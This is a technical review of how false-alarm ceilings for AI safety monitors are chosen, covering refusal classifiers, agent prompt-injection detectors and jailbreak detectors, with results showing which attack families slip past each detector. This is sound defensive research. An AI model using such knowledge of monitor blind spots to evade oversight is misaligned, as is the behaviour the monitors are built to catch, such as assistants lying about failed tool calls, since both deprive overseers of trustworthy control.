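| One miss costs as much as | Slope at the best point | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 100 | 0.03% | 5% | 15% |
| 100 false alarms | 10 | 1.5% | 36% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 1 | 18% | 82% | 0.4% |

The third row has more than 200 false alarms for every true one. The alarms are still worth reading if each takes someone a minute and a miss loses two working days, or roughly 1,000 minutes.

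A precision target also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. At the same base rate, an operator who wants half of this detector's flags to be correct has to use the threshold at which it catches 0.4% of bad items. The slope of the ROC curve there is about 634, so that threshold is best only if a miss is about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would rate a missed attack that low. Precision is an average over all flagged items, many of which score well above the threshold, whereas the best threshold depends on whether the lowest-scoring flagged item is worth flagging. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an item is worth flagging when it has at least about a 1% chance of being bad, and at that threshold 2.4% of all flags are correct.

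If the curve is not concave, several points may have the required slope, and the operator has to compare their total costs. The larger difficulty, as Bradley noted, is that the costs are rarely known. Gao gives a similar formula that weighs the benefit of detection against the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor. But the experiments did not measure the cost of a false alarm, so Gao sets false-alarm ceilings of 5% and 10% instead.

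### Harm to the people flagged

Reading time is a poor measure of the cost when an alarm puts a person under suspicion. The US National Research Council's 2003 report on the polygraph used the example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees. Suppose the test has an AUC of 0.90 and its scores fit the equal-spread model. A threshold that catches eight of the spies also flags about 1,660 innocent employees. If the agency raises the threshold until only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches two spies. (These counts come from the model, not from polygraph data.)

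The agency could set the ceiling by dividing the number of innocent people it is willing to put under suspicion by the number of innocent people it tests. A limit of ten people gives a ceiling of 10/9,990, or about 0.1%. Under the model, the test would catch one spy in ten at that ceiling. The agency would then have to decide whether testing everyone is worthwhile.

For a chatbot, the usual harm of a false alarm is a needless refusal. Anthropic has published rates for its constitutional classifiers, which block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rate and a 23% increase in computation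 limited the system's use in practice. The new version it describes flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial that ran alongside the live service.

Both figures are shares of all traffic, so they include any correct refusals. But harmful requests about such weapons are presumably very rare, so the false-alarm rate would barely exceed the flag rate even if every flag were wrong.

If refusals fell evenly on all users, someone who has five conversations a day would get about seven extra refusals a year at a false-alarm rate of 0.38% and about one at 0.05%. In practice, a chemist or a biology student is likely to see more of them than someone asking for recipes, so a rate that is negligible on average may still drive away particular groups.

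Anthropic reached the lower rate by redesigning the system, not just by raising a threshold. The new classifiers read each answer together with the question that prompted it, and the system combines them with activation probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a single method that got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

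The right ceiling also depends on what happens after an alarm. An intermediate version of Anthropic's system had two stages. A small classifier screened everything and passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one, and only the larger one could trigger a refusal. A false alarm at the first stage therefore used some computing time but did not affect the user. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. That rate would be intolerable if every flag caused a refusal. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, so the two together cost roughly 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, as much as running the larger one on everything.

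### What counts as one alarm

A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. An agent may take many steps to complete a task, and a monitor that scores each step has many chances to interrupt a harmless one. If each step has false-alarm rate p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. A monitor that meets a 5% ceiling on each step could therefore interrupt about two in five harmless ten-step tasks.

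Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If a harmless task contains unusual text, the monitor may flag every step that involves it. Gao notes that without assuming independence, the false-alarm rate per task can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. The lower end applies when all false alarms fall in the same few tasks, and the upper end when no task has more than one.

An operator can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per task over ten steps by allowing 0.5% per step, even if false alarms at different steps are correlated. Assuming independence would allow only slightly more, 0.51%. But if false alarms cluster in a few tasks, 0.5% per step is stricter than necessary and reduces detection. A better method is to take the highest score from each good task in the calibration set and choose the threshold so that at most 5% of those maxima exceed it. This measures the false-alarm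 rate per task directly. The operator should then measure detection per task as well, because the monitor also has several chances to catch a bad task.

Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare unless they all count the same unit, such as steps or sessions. AlignmentCheck flags a session if it flags any step, and with Llama it flagged 17.3% of good AgentDojo sessions. A false-alarm rate of 3.7% per step would produce that result in a session with five independent steps.

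### What a tighter ceiling costs

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured detection at three false-alarm ceilings. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested them on one set of familiar failures and seven sets kept out of the training data, such as jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They set each threshold using 2,160 safe conversations. The table gives the average detection rate over the eight sets for the guard model and two other methods.

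| Method | 2% ceiling | 1% ceiling | 0.5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 44.1% | 38.8% | 33.7% |
| Guard model plus a measure of how unusual its activations are | 56.3% | 43.1% | 34.9% |
| Language model asked how certain it is | 28.4% | 10.3% | 0.0% |

Halving the ceiling lowers the guard model's detection rate by about five percentage points each time. Whether that is a good trade depends on the base rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, 100,000 conversations include 100 unsafe ones. Going from 2% to 1% avoids about 1,000 false alarms and misses about five more unsafe conversations, or 190 false alarms avoided per extra miss. Going from 1% to 0.5% avoids only about 100 per extra miss. By the slope rule, an operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 150 false alarms should choose 1% from these three measured ceilings.

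Detection varied widely around the average. At the 1% false-alarm ceiling, the guard model caught 91% of the familiar failures and 83% of the replies that tried to control the user, but under 1% of the cases in which an assistant lied about a failed or missing tool, and none of the insecure code. A tighter ceiling could barely lower detection on those last two sets because it is already at or near zero.

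The ceiling also changes which methods look worthwhile. Adding the measure of unusual activations gains 12 percentage points at a 2% ceiling but only about one at 0.5%. (At 1% the gain is four to six points, depending on whether the combined method's result is taken as 43.1% or as the 44.8% given in the main results.) The language model that rates its own certainty catches more than a quarter of failures at 2% but none at 0.5%. Feng and colleagues found a related problem when the same model rated how well conversations follow a set of rules. It occasionally scored safe conversations as badly as unsafe ones, which forces the threshold to an extreme value.

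### Conventional ceilings

Most of the ceilings in these studies are conventions. Feng and colleagues use 1% for their main results, and Gao uses 5% and 10%. During development, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their later 0.05% is a rate they measured, not a ceiling they chose beforehand, though problems in deployment did lead them to seek a rate below 0.38%. Abbasi and colleagues fix the detection rate on the training data instead of the false-alarm rate, and Advani uses flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20% to illustrate different amounts of reviewing.

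A researcher who doesn't know where a detector will run can hardly do better than use a conventional ceiling. An operator can check whether that ceiling suits a particular deployment by using the precision formula to calculate how common bad items would have to be. If the detector catches 50% of bad items, at least one item in 11 must be bad for half of all flags to be correct at a 5% false-alarm rate. The requirement falls to one in 51 at a 1% rate and one in 501 at 0.1%. Someone screening for attacks that occur once in 100,000 sessions would need a false-alarm rate of 0.0005% for the same precision, or a second check that is practical to run on every alarm.

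## Prompt-injection detectors in AI agents

An AI agent reads text that other people wrote, such as emails, web pages and product listings. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text, hoping the agent will carry them out using the user's files, money or accounts. One low-overhead defence is a detector that scores each tool output (whatever a tool returns to the agent) before the agent reads it. If the score passes a threshold, the system drops the output or stops the agent. A false alarm therefore prevents the agent from completing the user's task, because the agent can't summarise an email that has been withheld from it.

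Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They tested a detector from the company ProtectAI that stopped the agent whenever it flagged anything, and its many false alarms made the agent much less useful. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, later found that the second version of ProtectAI's detector flags 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold. A task involves three or four outputs on average, so the detector would stop 69% of tasks even with no attacker present. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per output, it would stop at most 3.5% of them.

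In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that the false-alarm rate must be kept low because harmless inputs far outnumber attacks, and they doubt that any model provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives the same reason for reporting detection at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the AUC.

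### How Liu tested the detectors

Liu's October 2026 study covers fifteen small downloadable detectors, with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and two language-model judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are general-purpose models from 2024. Each judge's prompt contains the user's request, one tool output, and a question about whether the output is an attempt to get the assistant to go beyond that request. The judge's score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

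AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls without an agent and collected 339 outputs, all harmless, then ran them again with an attack in every place where an outsider could write. Liu labeled an output as injected if it differed between the two runs and as good otherwise. Each attack template changed 144 outputs and left 195 unchanged. The main test uses three templates, so it has 432 injected outputs and 585 good ones, which are the same 195 counted three times.

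Comparing the runs avoids an error in Liu's first method, which searched each output for the planted text. AgentDojo reformats long text, so that search labelled every output with one kind of attack as harmless.

The other agent benchmark is tau-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It has no place for attacks, so Liu planted them in product names, which an outside seller could write on a real marketplace. This gave 584 injected outputs to compare with 1,533 good ones. Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and programming questions with planted instructions. On each set, Liu chose the threshold that flags 1% of the good items and measured the detection rate at that threshold.

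### Similar AUCs and very different detection

The table shows AgentDojo results for the four methods Liu examined most closely. PIGuard is a detector whose developers tried to reduce false alarms.

| Method | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Least that a concave curve allows | False alarms at default threshold | Detection at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.82 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 20.0% | 58.6% |
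| PIGuard | 0.83 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen judge | 0.90 | 57.4% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 77.5% |
| Llama judge | 0.93 | 55.3% | 7.1% | 11.8% | 87.0% |

At the 1% ceiling, ProtectAI v2 catches two of the 432 injected outputs, and PIGuard catches nine. The judges' AUCs are only 0.07 to 0.11 higher, but they catch more than half. (The Llama judge's interval runs from 27% to 75%, so the order of the two judges is uncertain.)

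ProtectAI v2's detection rate is below the 2.8% that a concave curve with its AUC would guarantee, as is its whole 95% interval (0.0% to 1.2%). So good outputs are concentrated at the very top of its ranking, as the newsletters were in the email example. At this threshold, the detector is about twice as likely to flag a good output as an injected one. An operator would catch more attacks (2.9%) at the same 1% false-alarm rate by keeping the default threshold and acting on a random one in twenty flags. PIGuard's detection rate is also below the minimum for a concave curve with its AUC, but its interval reaches 4.4%, so that could be chance.

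Even the AUCs of these two classifiers are probably too high. The comparison uses only the 195 outputs that no outsider can write to as good items. The other 144 were also harmless before the attack was inserted, and Liu's false-alarm rates imply that ProtectAI v2 flags about 63 of them (44%) when they are clean. It flags 59% when they contain an attack. Much of its apparent success therefore comes from flagging a type of output, such as an email or a listing, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The same calculation for PIGuard gives 42% without an attack and 73% with one. The tau-bench comparison avoids this problem because its good items include clean product listings.

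Jacob and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a separate test set of about 24,000 items. They trained six language models of different sizes and families as detectors, each on the same 20,000 examples.

| Base model | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
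| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

FLAN-T5-small would catch about 46% at a 1% false-alarm ceiling if its scores fitted the equal-spread model, six times what it actually catches. FLAN-T5-large has a better AUC than FLAN-T5-base but detects less at 1% and more at 0.1%, so the better choice depends on the ceiling. Only the largest model has an AUC high enough to guarantee much detection. Any detector with its AUC of 0.998 must catch at least roughly 80% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At 0.1%, even this AUC guarantees nothing, so the 65% this model catches there does not follow from its AUC.

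Older detectors did far worse on the same test. Meta's PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.874 but caught only 12.8% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, although Meta had reported 71% at that rate on its own data. InjecGuard caught more attacks, 20.4%, despite its lower AUC of 0.765.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

These detectors raise false alarms on some plain tool outputs. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to change a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns a one-line message confirming the change. PIGuard gives that message the maximum score of 1.00.

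One known cause of false alarms is harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of such prompts. Several open detectors, including ProtectAI v2 and PromptGuard, got less than 60% of them right, when guessing would get 50%. The InjecGuard detector was meant to fix this, and in Liu's tests it gives exactly the same scores as PIGuard. Any improvement on trigger words did not carry over to tool outputs, where PIGuard still flags 29.5% of the clean AgentDojo set.

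AgentDojo's outputs label each piece of data with a field name. Removing those names cuts PIGuard's false alarms at the default threshold from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. But when the threshold is set to allow at most 1% false alarms, detection rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%. Removing the names lowers the scores of the many benign outputs that scored moderately high, but leaves the few highest scores, which set the threshold, mostly unchanged.

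The obvious remedy for false alarms is to retrain the detector on the harmless text that causes them. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *PIDS-Bench*, using prompts rather than tool outputs. They trained three detectors and ran them on harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) above 0.98 on test data that resembled its training data, but it flagged about a third of these prompts. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while keeping false alarms on these prompts at 10% or lower.

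Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts that Shire and Kim had written in the same style. Many false alarms remained on the outside prompts, and adding more examples did not help. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. But an operator who retrains a detector should probably use harmless outputs from the agent's own tools, although Shire and Kim did not test whether examples matched to the outside prompts would nearly eliminate those false alarms too.

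### More information, better ranking, fewer attacks caught

Sheltron, a detector released in 2026, can read a segment of trusted text alongside the text it screens. Liu used this segment to give it the user's request, which should help because an instruction unrelated to the request is more suspicious. On AgentDojo, Sheltron's AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of injections it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

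The two results are compatible because a few high-scoring benign outputs determine the threshold, as with the calibration emails earlier. The AgentDojo test has only 195 distinct benign outputs, so if two of them rose above every attack, detection at a 1% false-alarm limit would drop to zero, while the AUC would fall by about 0.01 at most. Including the user's request evidently improved the ranking lower down enough to more than offset any AUC loss from errors at the top.

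On tau-bench, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate also fell, from 95.2% to 65.4%, and false alarms at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. On BIPIA, detection fell from 57.2% to 8.0%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use of the segment, and Liu suggests that the model may never have seen such inputs in training. Knowing the user's request may still be useful, since both judges read it and do fairly well. A team that compared the two versions of Sheltron by AUC on AgentDojo would have picked the one that catches less than half as many attacks.

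Sheltron also accepts a label for where a text came from. Labeling AgentDojo outputs as tool results, instead of using a generic label, cut false alarms at the default threshold from 28.6% to 10.6%, but it also cut detection at the 1% false-alarm ceiling from 30.3% to 20.1%. On tau-bench, the same label improved both figures. Sheltron's model card gives an F1 score of 0.96 on a mixture of public test sets, which doesn't show these effects.

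### Results that change with the benchmark

The next table compares seven of the fifteen detectors on all three benchmarks. The first three numeric columns give the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, with the threshold chosen separately on each benchmark. The last two give the false-alarm rate on clean outputs at the default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | tau-bench | BIPIA | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, tau-bench |
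|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

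A detector can be useful even under a low limit on false alarms. Horizon-Labs catches 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of the tau-bench ones, and Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 also catch more than half of the attacks in each benchmark.

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and third from last on AgentDojo. Liu used Kendall's tau to measure how well rankings agree across benchmarks. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For detection, it is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With fifteen detectors, neither value is distinguishable from chance. Rankings by false-alarm rate at the default threshold agree much better across the two agent benchmarks, with a tau of 0.67. A team can therefore learn something about false alarms from results on someone else's agent,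 but should be wary of relying on the detection rates.

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because it was trained on part of it. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in the training data that PIGuard's developers published. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and the published data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half but none from the test half. The 95.1% comes from test-half attacks only, so PIGuard had not memorised the answers, but the two halves are alike and their attacks sit in the same kinds of emails and tables. Liu notes that Mozilla.ai relied on BIPIA when it compared nine detectors in 2025 and judged PIGuard effective against planted instructions.

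Training a detector on an attack's wording seems to matter less than training it on that wording in the kind of text where the attack will appear. Liu's tau-bench attacks come from the InjecAgent benchmark, and PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 as short prompts. When the attacks were placed inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases using attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the cases using the others. Only nine attacks were absent from the training data, so the comparison is rough, but it should have revealed a large benefit from training on the same wording.

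Horizon-Labs is a contrasting example of the same pattern. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found no attack text from the three benchmarks in the five relevant data sets, though the search would miss paraphrases. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs.

Training on agent inputs can be only part of the explanation. Sheltron's developers also say they trained it on agent inputs, but it catches 20.1% on AgentDojo, while Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such training, catches 69.4%. PIGuard and Horizon-Labs are the only two of the fifteen detectors whose developers published enough for Liu to check.

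Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. Every AgentDojo attack is meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes attacks that make the model do an unrelated but harmless task or change how it answers the user. No method except PIGuard caught more than 39% of the unrelated-task attacks, and most caught under 20%. The Qwen judge caught more than 60% of the attacks planted in programming answers but 1% of those that alter the reply to the user. Liu asked the judge about actions and tasks that the user did not request. Liu did not try other wordings, so a different question might catch more of the attacks that alter the reply.

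### How far the figures can be trusted

Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records. Real web pages and documents are messier, and since changing the formatting alone can cut false alarms by two thirds, the absolute rates will probably differ in a working system. Liu also chose where to plant the tau-bench attacks, and putting them in customer reviews instead of product names might have favoured other detectors.

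All the attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks. An attacker who can try many versions against a particular detector will find some that get through, so Liu treats the detection rates, including Horizon-Labs' 100%, as upper bounds. The false-alarm rates do not depend on the attacker.

Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same good outputs used for the test, which makes every detector look better than it is. An operator has to choose a threshold in advance and accept whatever false-alarm rate it produces on new outputs. The AgentDojo threshold is especially unreliable, because at 1% only one or two of the 195 different outputs can score above it. Jacob and colleagues also set their thresholds on test data, and say in retrospect that they should have used separate validation data. Separate data solves the problem only if it resembles the data the detector will later be used on. The company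 NeuralTrust sets the threshold of its detector, *prompt-guard-oss-small*, for 1% false alarms on validation data, but warns in the model card that this does not guarantee 1% on unrelated or production data.

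## Jailbreak detectors and thresholds that do not transfer

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measures how false alarms and detection change when an operator sets a jailbreak detector's threshold on one collection of harmless items and applies it to another. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a chatbot produce something it would normally refuse.

Their four main detectors read signals inside the chat model as it processes a prompt, because harmful intent may show up there even when the wording disguises it. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (the changes to the model's weights that training on the prompt would cause) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusing. The third is an activation probe. The fourth, MTK, tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. For comparison, they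 included windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is. They tested every detector on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and twelve families of published jailbreak prompts.

### From a prompt to a score and a threshold

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced MTK. It keeps 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless ones. If mⱼ malicious references are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one, this average is

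r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ, summed over j = 1 to k.

With the default k of 10, r is 5.5 if the ten nearest references are all harmless, and 25.5 if 20 malicious references are nearer than the ten nearest harmless ones. An isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how easily random splits separate one point from the rest, learns what sequences of r look like for harmless prompts. A new prompt scores high when its sequence is unusual.

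The threshold comes from a calibration set C of harmless prompts. For a false-alarm ceiling α, it is

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C}),

where s(x) is the score of prompt x and Q₁₋α is the (1 − α) quantile, the value that a share α of the scores exceed. A new harmless prompt from the same source then has a chance of roughly α of exceeding the threshold, but the rule promises nothing about prompts from another source.

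Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK catches 95% of the GCG family of jailbreaks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues came close to this on Llama-2, catching 92.9% of a version of the same family. They set the threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions, and the false-alarm rate on other Dolly prompts stayed near 5%.

### Curated instructions and real users' prompts

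Dolly's prompts differ from what real users type. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote them, with answers, to train a chatbot, as Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected about 10,000 opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna, and labelled 7% of them toxic. Tehabsim and colleagues applied the thresholds they had set on Dolly to harmless prompts from this collection. The table gives the resulting false-alarm rates, which should all have been about 5%.

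| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Activation probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A threshold set on 200 prompts is subject to chance error, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that this error would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 results are higher than that.

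False-alarm rates rose because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so the quantile rule sets the threshold too low for real users. MTK gives Dolly prompts lower scores partly because its harmless references include 300 of them, so a new Dolly prompt is likely to have close harmless neighbours and an ordinary sequence of ranks. The activation probe was trained on the same references. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use them, and their false-alarm rates rose as well. Dolly's instructions, which employees wrote for a training set, are probably also more uniform than what people type into a chatbot.

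The Dolly calibration set was smaller than the main ToxicChat set of about 1,000 prompts, so size might have explained the difference. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat subsets the same size as the Dolly set. These thresholds still gave fewer false alarms on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did.

They also repeated the test on *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Thresholds set on Dolly gave false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak hardly changed this, so a few mislabelled attacks were not responsible. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

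*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar shift in a detector of backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector treats low agreement about the model's next words as suspicious. Agreement is high on harmless structured tasks, such as mathematics problems, but lower and more varied on harmless summarization, so a threshold suited to mathematics could raise many false alarms on summaries. The signal still ranked well on the difficult summarization set, with an AUC of 0.874, and *SpecGuard* recommends recalibrating on representative traffic rather than training a new detector for each kind of text.

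### Detection after recalibration

Recalibrating on ToxicChat lowered MTK's false-alarm rates on new ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama-2 its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. In the family that Tehabsim and colleagues had used to check the published result, MTK detected 18 of 42 prompts, down from 39. Much of the original detection had depended on a threshold that would also flag almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

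Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, found the same trade-off in five production classifiers. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5–92% of harmless paraphrases. Calibrating the threshold with paraphrases of each prompt brought false alarms to 11–23%, but detection on a jailbreak benchmark dropped from 36–100% to 10–42%. Punjabi chose harmless prompts from collections designed to provoke needless refusals, so these false-alarm rates are probably higher than ordinary traffic would produce.

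A detector can also miss almost every attack after its threshold is recalibrated. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reset the threshold of ProtectAI's second prompt-injection detector to give 1% false alarms on harmless documents from two new test sets. Those documents scored so high that the threshold had to go to the top of the scale, where the detector missed 98% of the attacks in one set and 99% in the other.

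### Families that the average hides

MTK's detection rate on Llama-2 averages 57.0%, but MTK catches almost all prompts in some families and almost none in others. The next table shows four families with 500 prompts each. Each cell gives the AUC, then the detection rate at the threshold recalibrated to target 5% false alarms.

| Jailbreak family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
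| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

An average over attack families reflects an operator's actual protection only if attackers use each family equally often. An attacker who learns which family gets through can use it every time. The families that get through also differ between models, so an operator who replaces Llama-3 with Mistral gains protection against SAA but loses most of the protection against AutoDAN and DrAttack.

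All the prompts in the SAA test set contain the same harmful request, which might have explained the result. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 prompts of the same form, each with a different request. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, similar to its earlier results. When the researchers removed the text that this attack family adds at the end, MTK caught more than 93% of the same prompts on the two Llama models.

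### A cliff in the detection curve

On Llama-2, MTK catches 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a threshold that flags 5.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. At a slightly lower threshold, which flags 7.6% of the harmless prompts, it catches all the SAA prompts.

The test used 500 harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. Only 11 harmless prompts score between the two thresholds, but 443 of the 500 attacks do. The attacks probably get similar scores because they all have the same form. A small change in the threshold can therefore change whether the detector flags most of them.

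You cannot tell from the AUC on which side of the ceiling this happens. A detection curve that passes through 11.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and first reaches 100% at 7.6% must have an area between 0.93 and 0.95, which is consistent with the reported 0.942. With that AUC, the equal-spread model would give about 73% detection at a 5.4% false-alarm rate, and any concave curve would give at least 47%, but MTK's curve is far from concave here.

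If all the attacks in a family had the same score, detection would jump from 0% to 100% at a false-alarm rate of 1 − AUC. For SAA, that rate is 1.9% on Mistral, 5.8% on Llama-2 and 8.2% on Llama-3. With a 5% ceiling, the detector would catch every SAA prompt on Mistral and none on the two Llama models, which is close to what Tehabsim and colleagues measured. On Mistral, MTK catches all the SAA prompts at the 5% setting but only 0.2% of them at the 1% setting.

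Ordinary chance error in the threshold could therefore turn the Llama-2 miss into full detection. The Llama-3 miss is less sensitive to such error. An operator using Llama-2 could lower the threshold and catch the whole family, with about two more false alarms per 100 harmless prompts. Acting on a random two thirds of the flags at that lower threshold would keep false alarms near 5% and catch about two thirds of the attacks, but an attacker who can keep trying would soon get one through.

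### Detection at a 1% ceiling

With false alarms capped at 1%, the highest average detection rate for any internal detector on any of the four models is 41.6%, from the activation probe on Llama-3. MTK has the highest mean AUC in the study, 0.962 on the same model, but detects only 17.4% of jailbreaks. The table gives the Llama-3 results, with SAA separately in the last two columns.

| Detector | Mean AUC | Mean detection, 1% setting | Mean detection, 5% setting | AUC on SAA | SAA detection, 5% setting |
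|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% | 0.832 | 0.8% |
| Activation probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% | 0.586 | 0.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% | 0.090 | 0.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% | 1.000 | 100% |

Windowed perplexity ranks prompts only slightly better than chance on average, yet at a 1% false-alarm rate it catches nearly as many attacks as MTK. On Llama-2 it catches more (17.1% against MTK's 12.5%), although its mean AUC is 0.574 and MTK's is 0.935. It scores SAA prompts higher than any harmless prompt, and that family alone adds 8.3 percentage points to the average over twelve attack families. Its mean AUC is poor because it does less well on fluent jailbreaks, but ranking errors below the 1% threshold don't affect the detection rate.

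Zhang and colleagues' published evaluation of MTK reports much better detection at the same false-alarm ceiling, but only for the GCG family, where MTK detected 74% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 19% at 0.1%. Tehabsim and colleagues report that MTK's average detection rate across all twelve families is between 12.5% and 36.9%, depending on the model.

These comparisons don't rank the detectors, because Tehabsim and colleagues made their own adaptations of GradSafe for three of the models and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect throughout. The measured false-alarm rates also missed their targets slightly. The probe's 41.6% came with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% (two of 500 harmless prompts), and MTK's rate on Vicuna was 2.0%.

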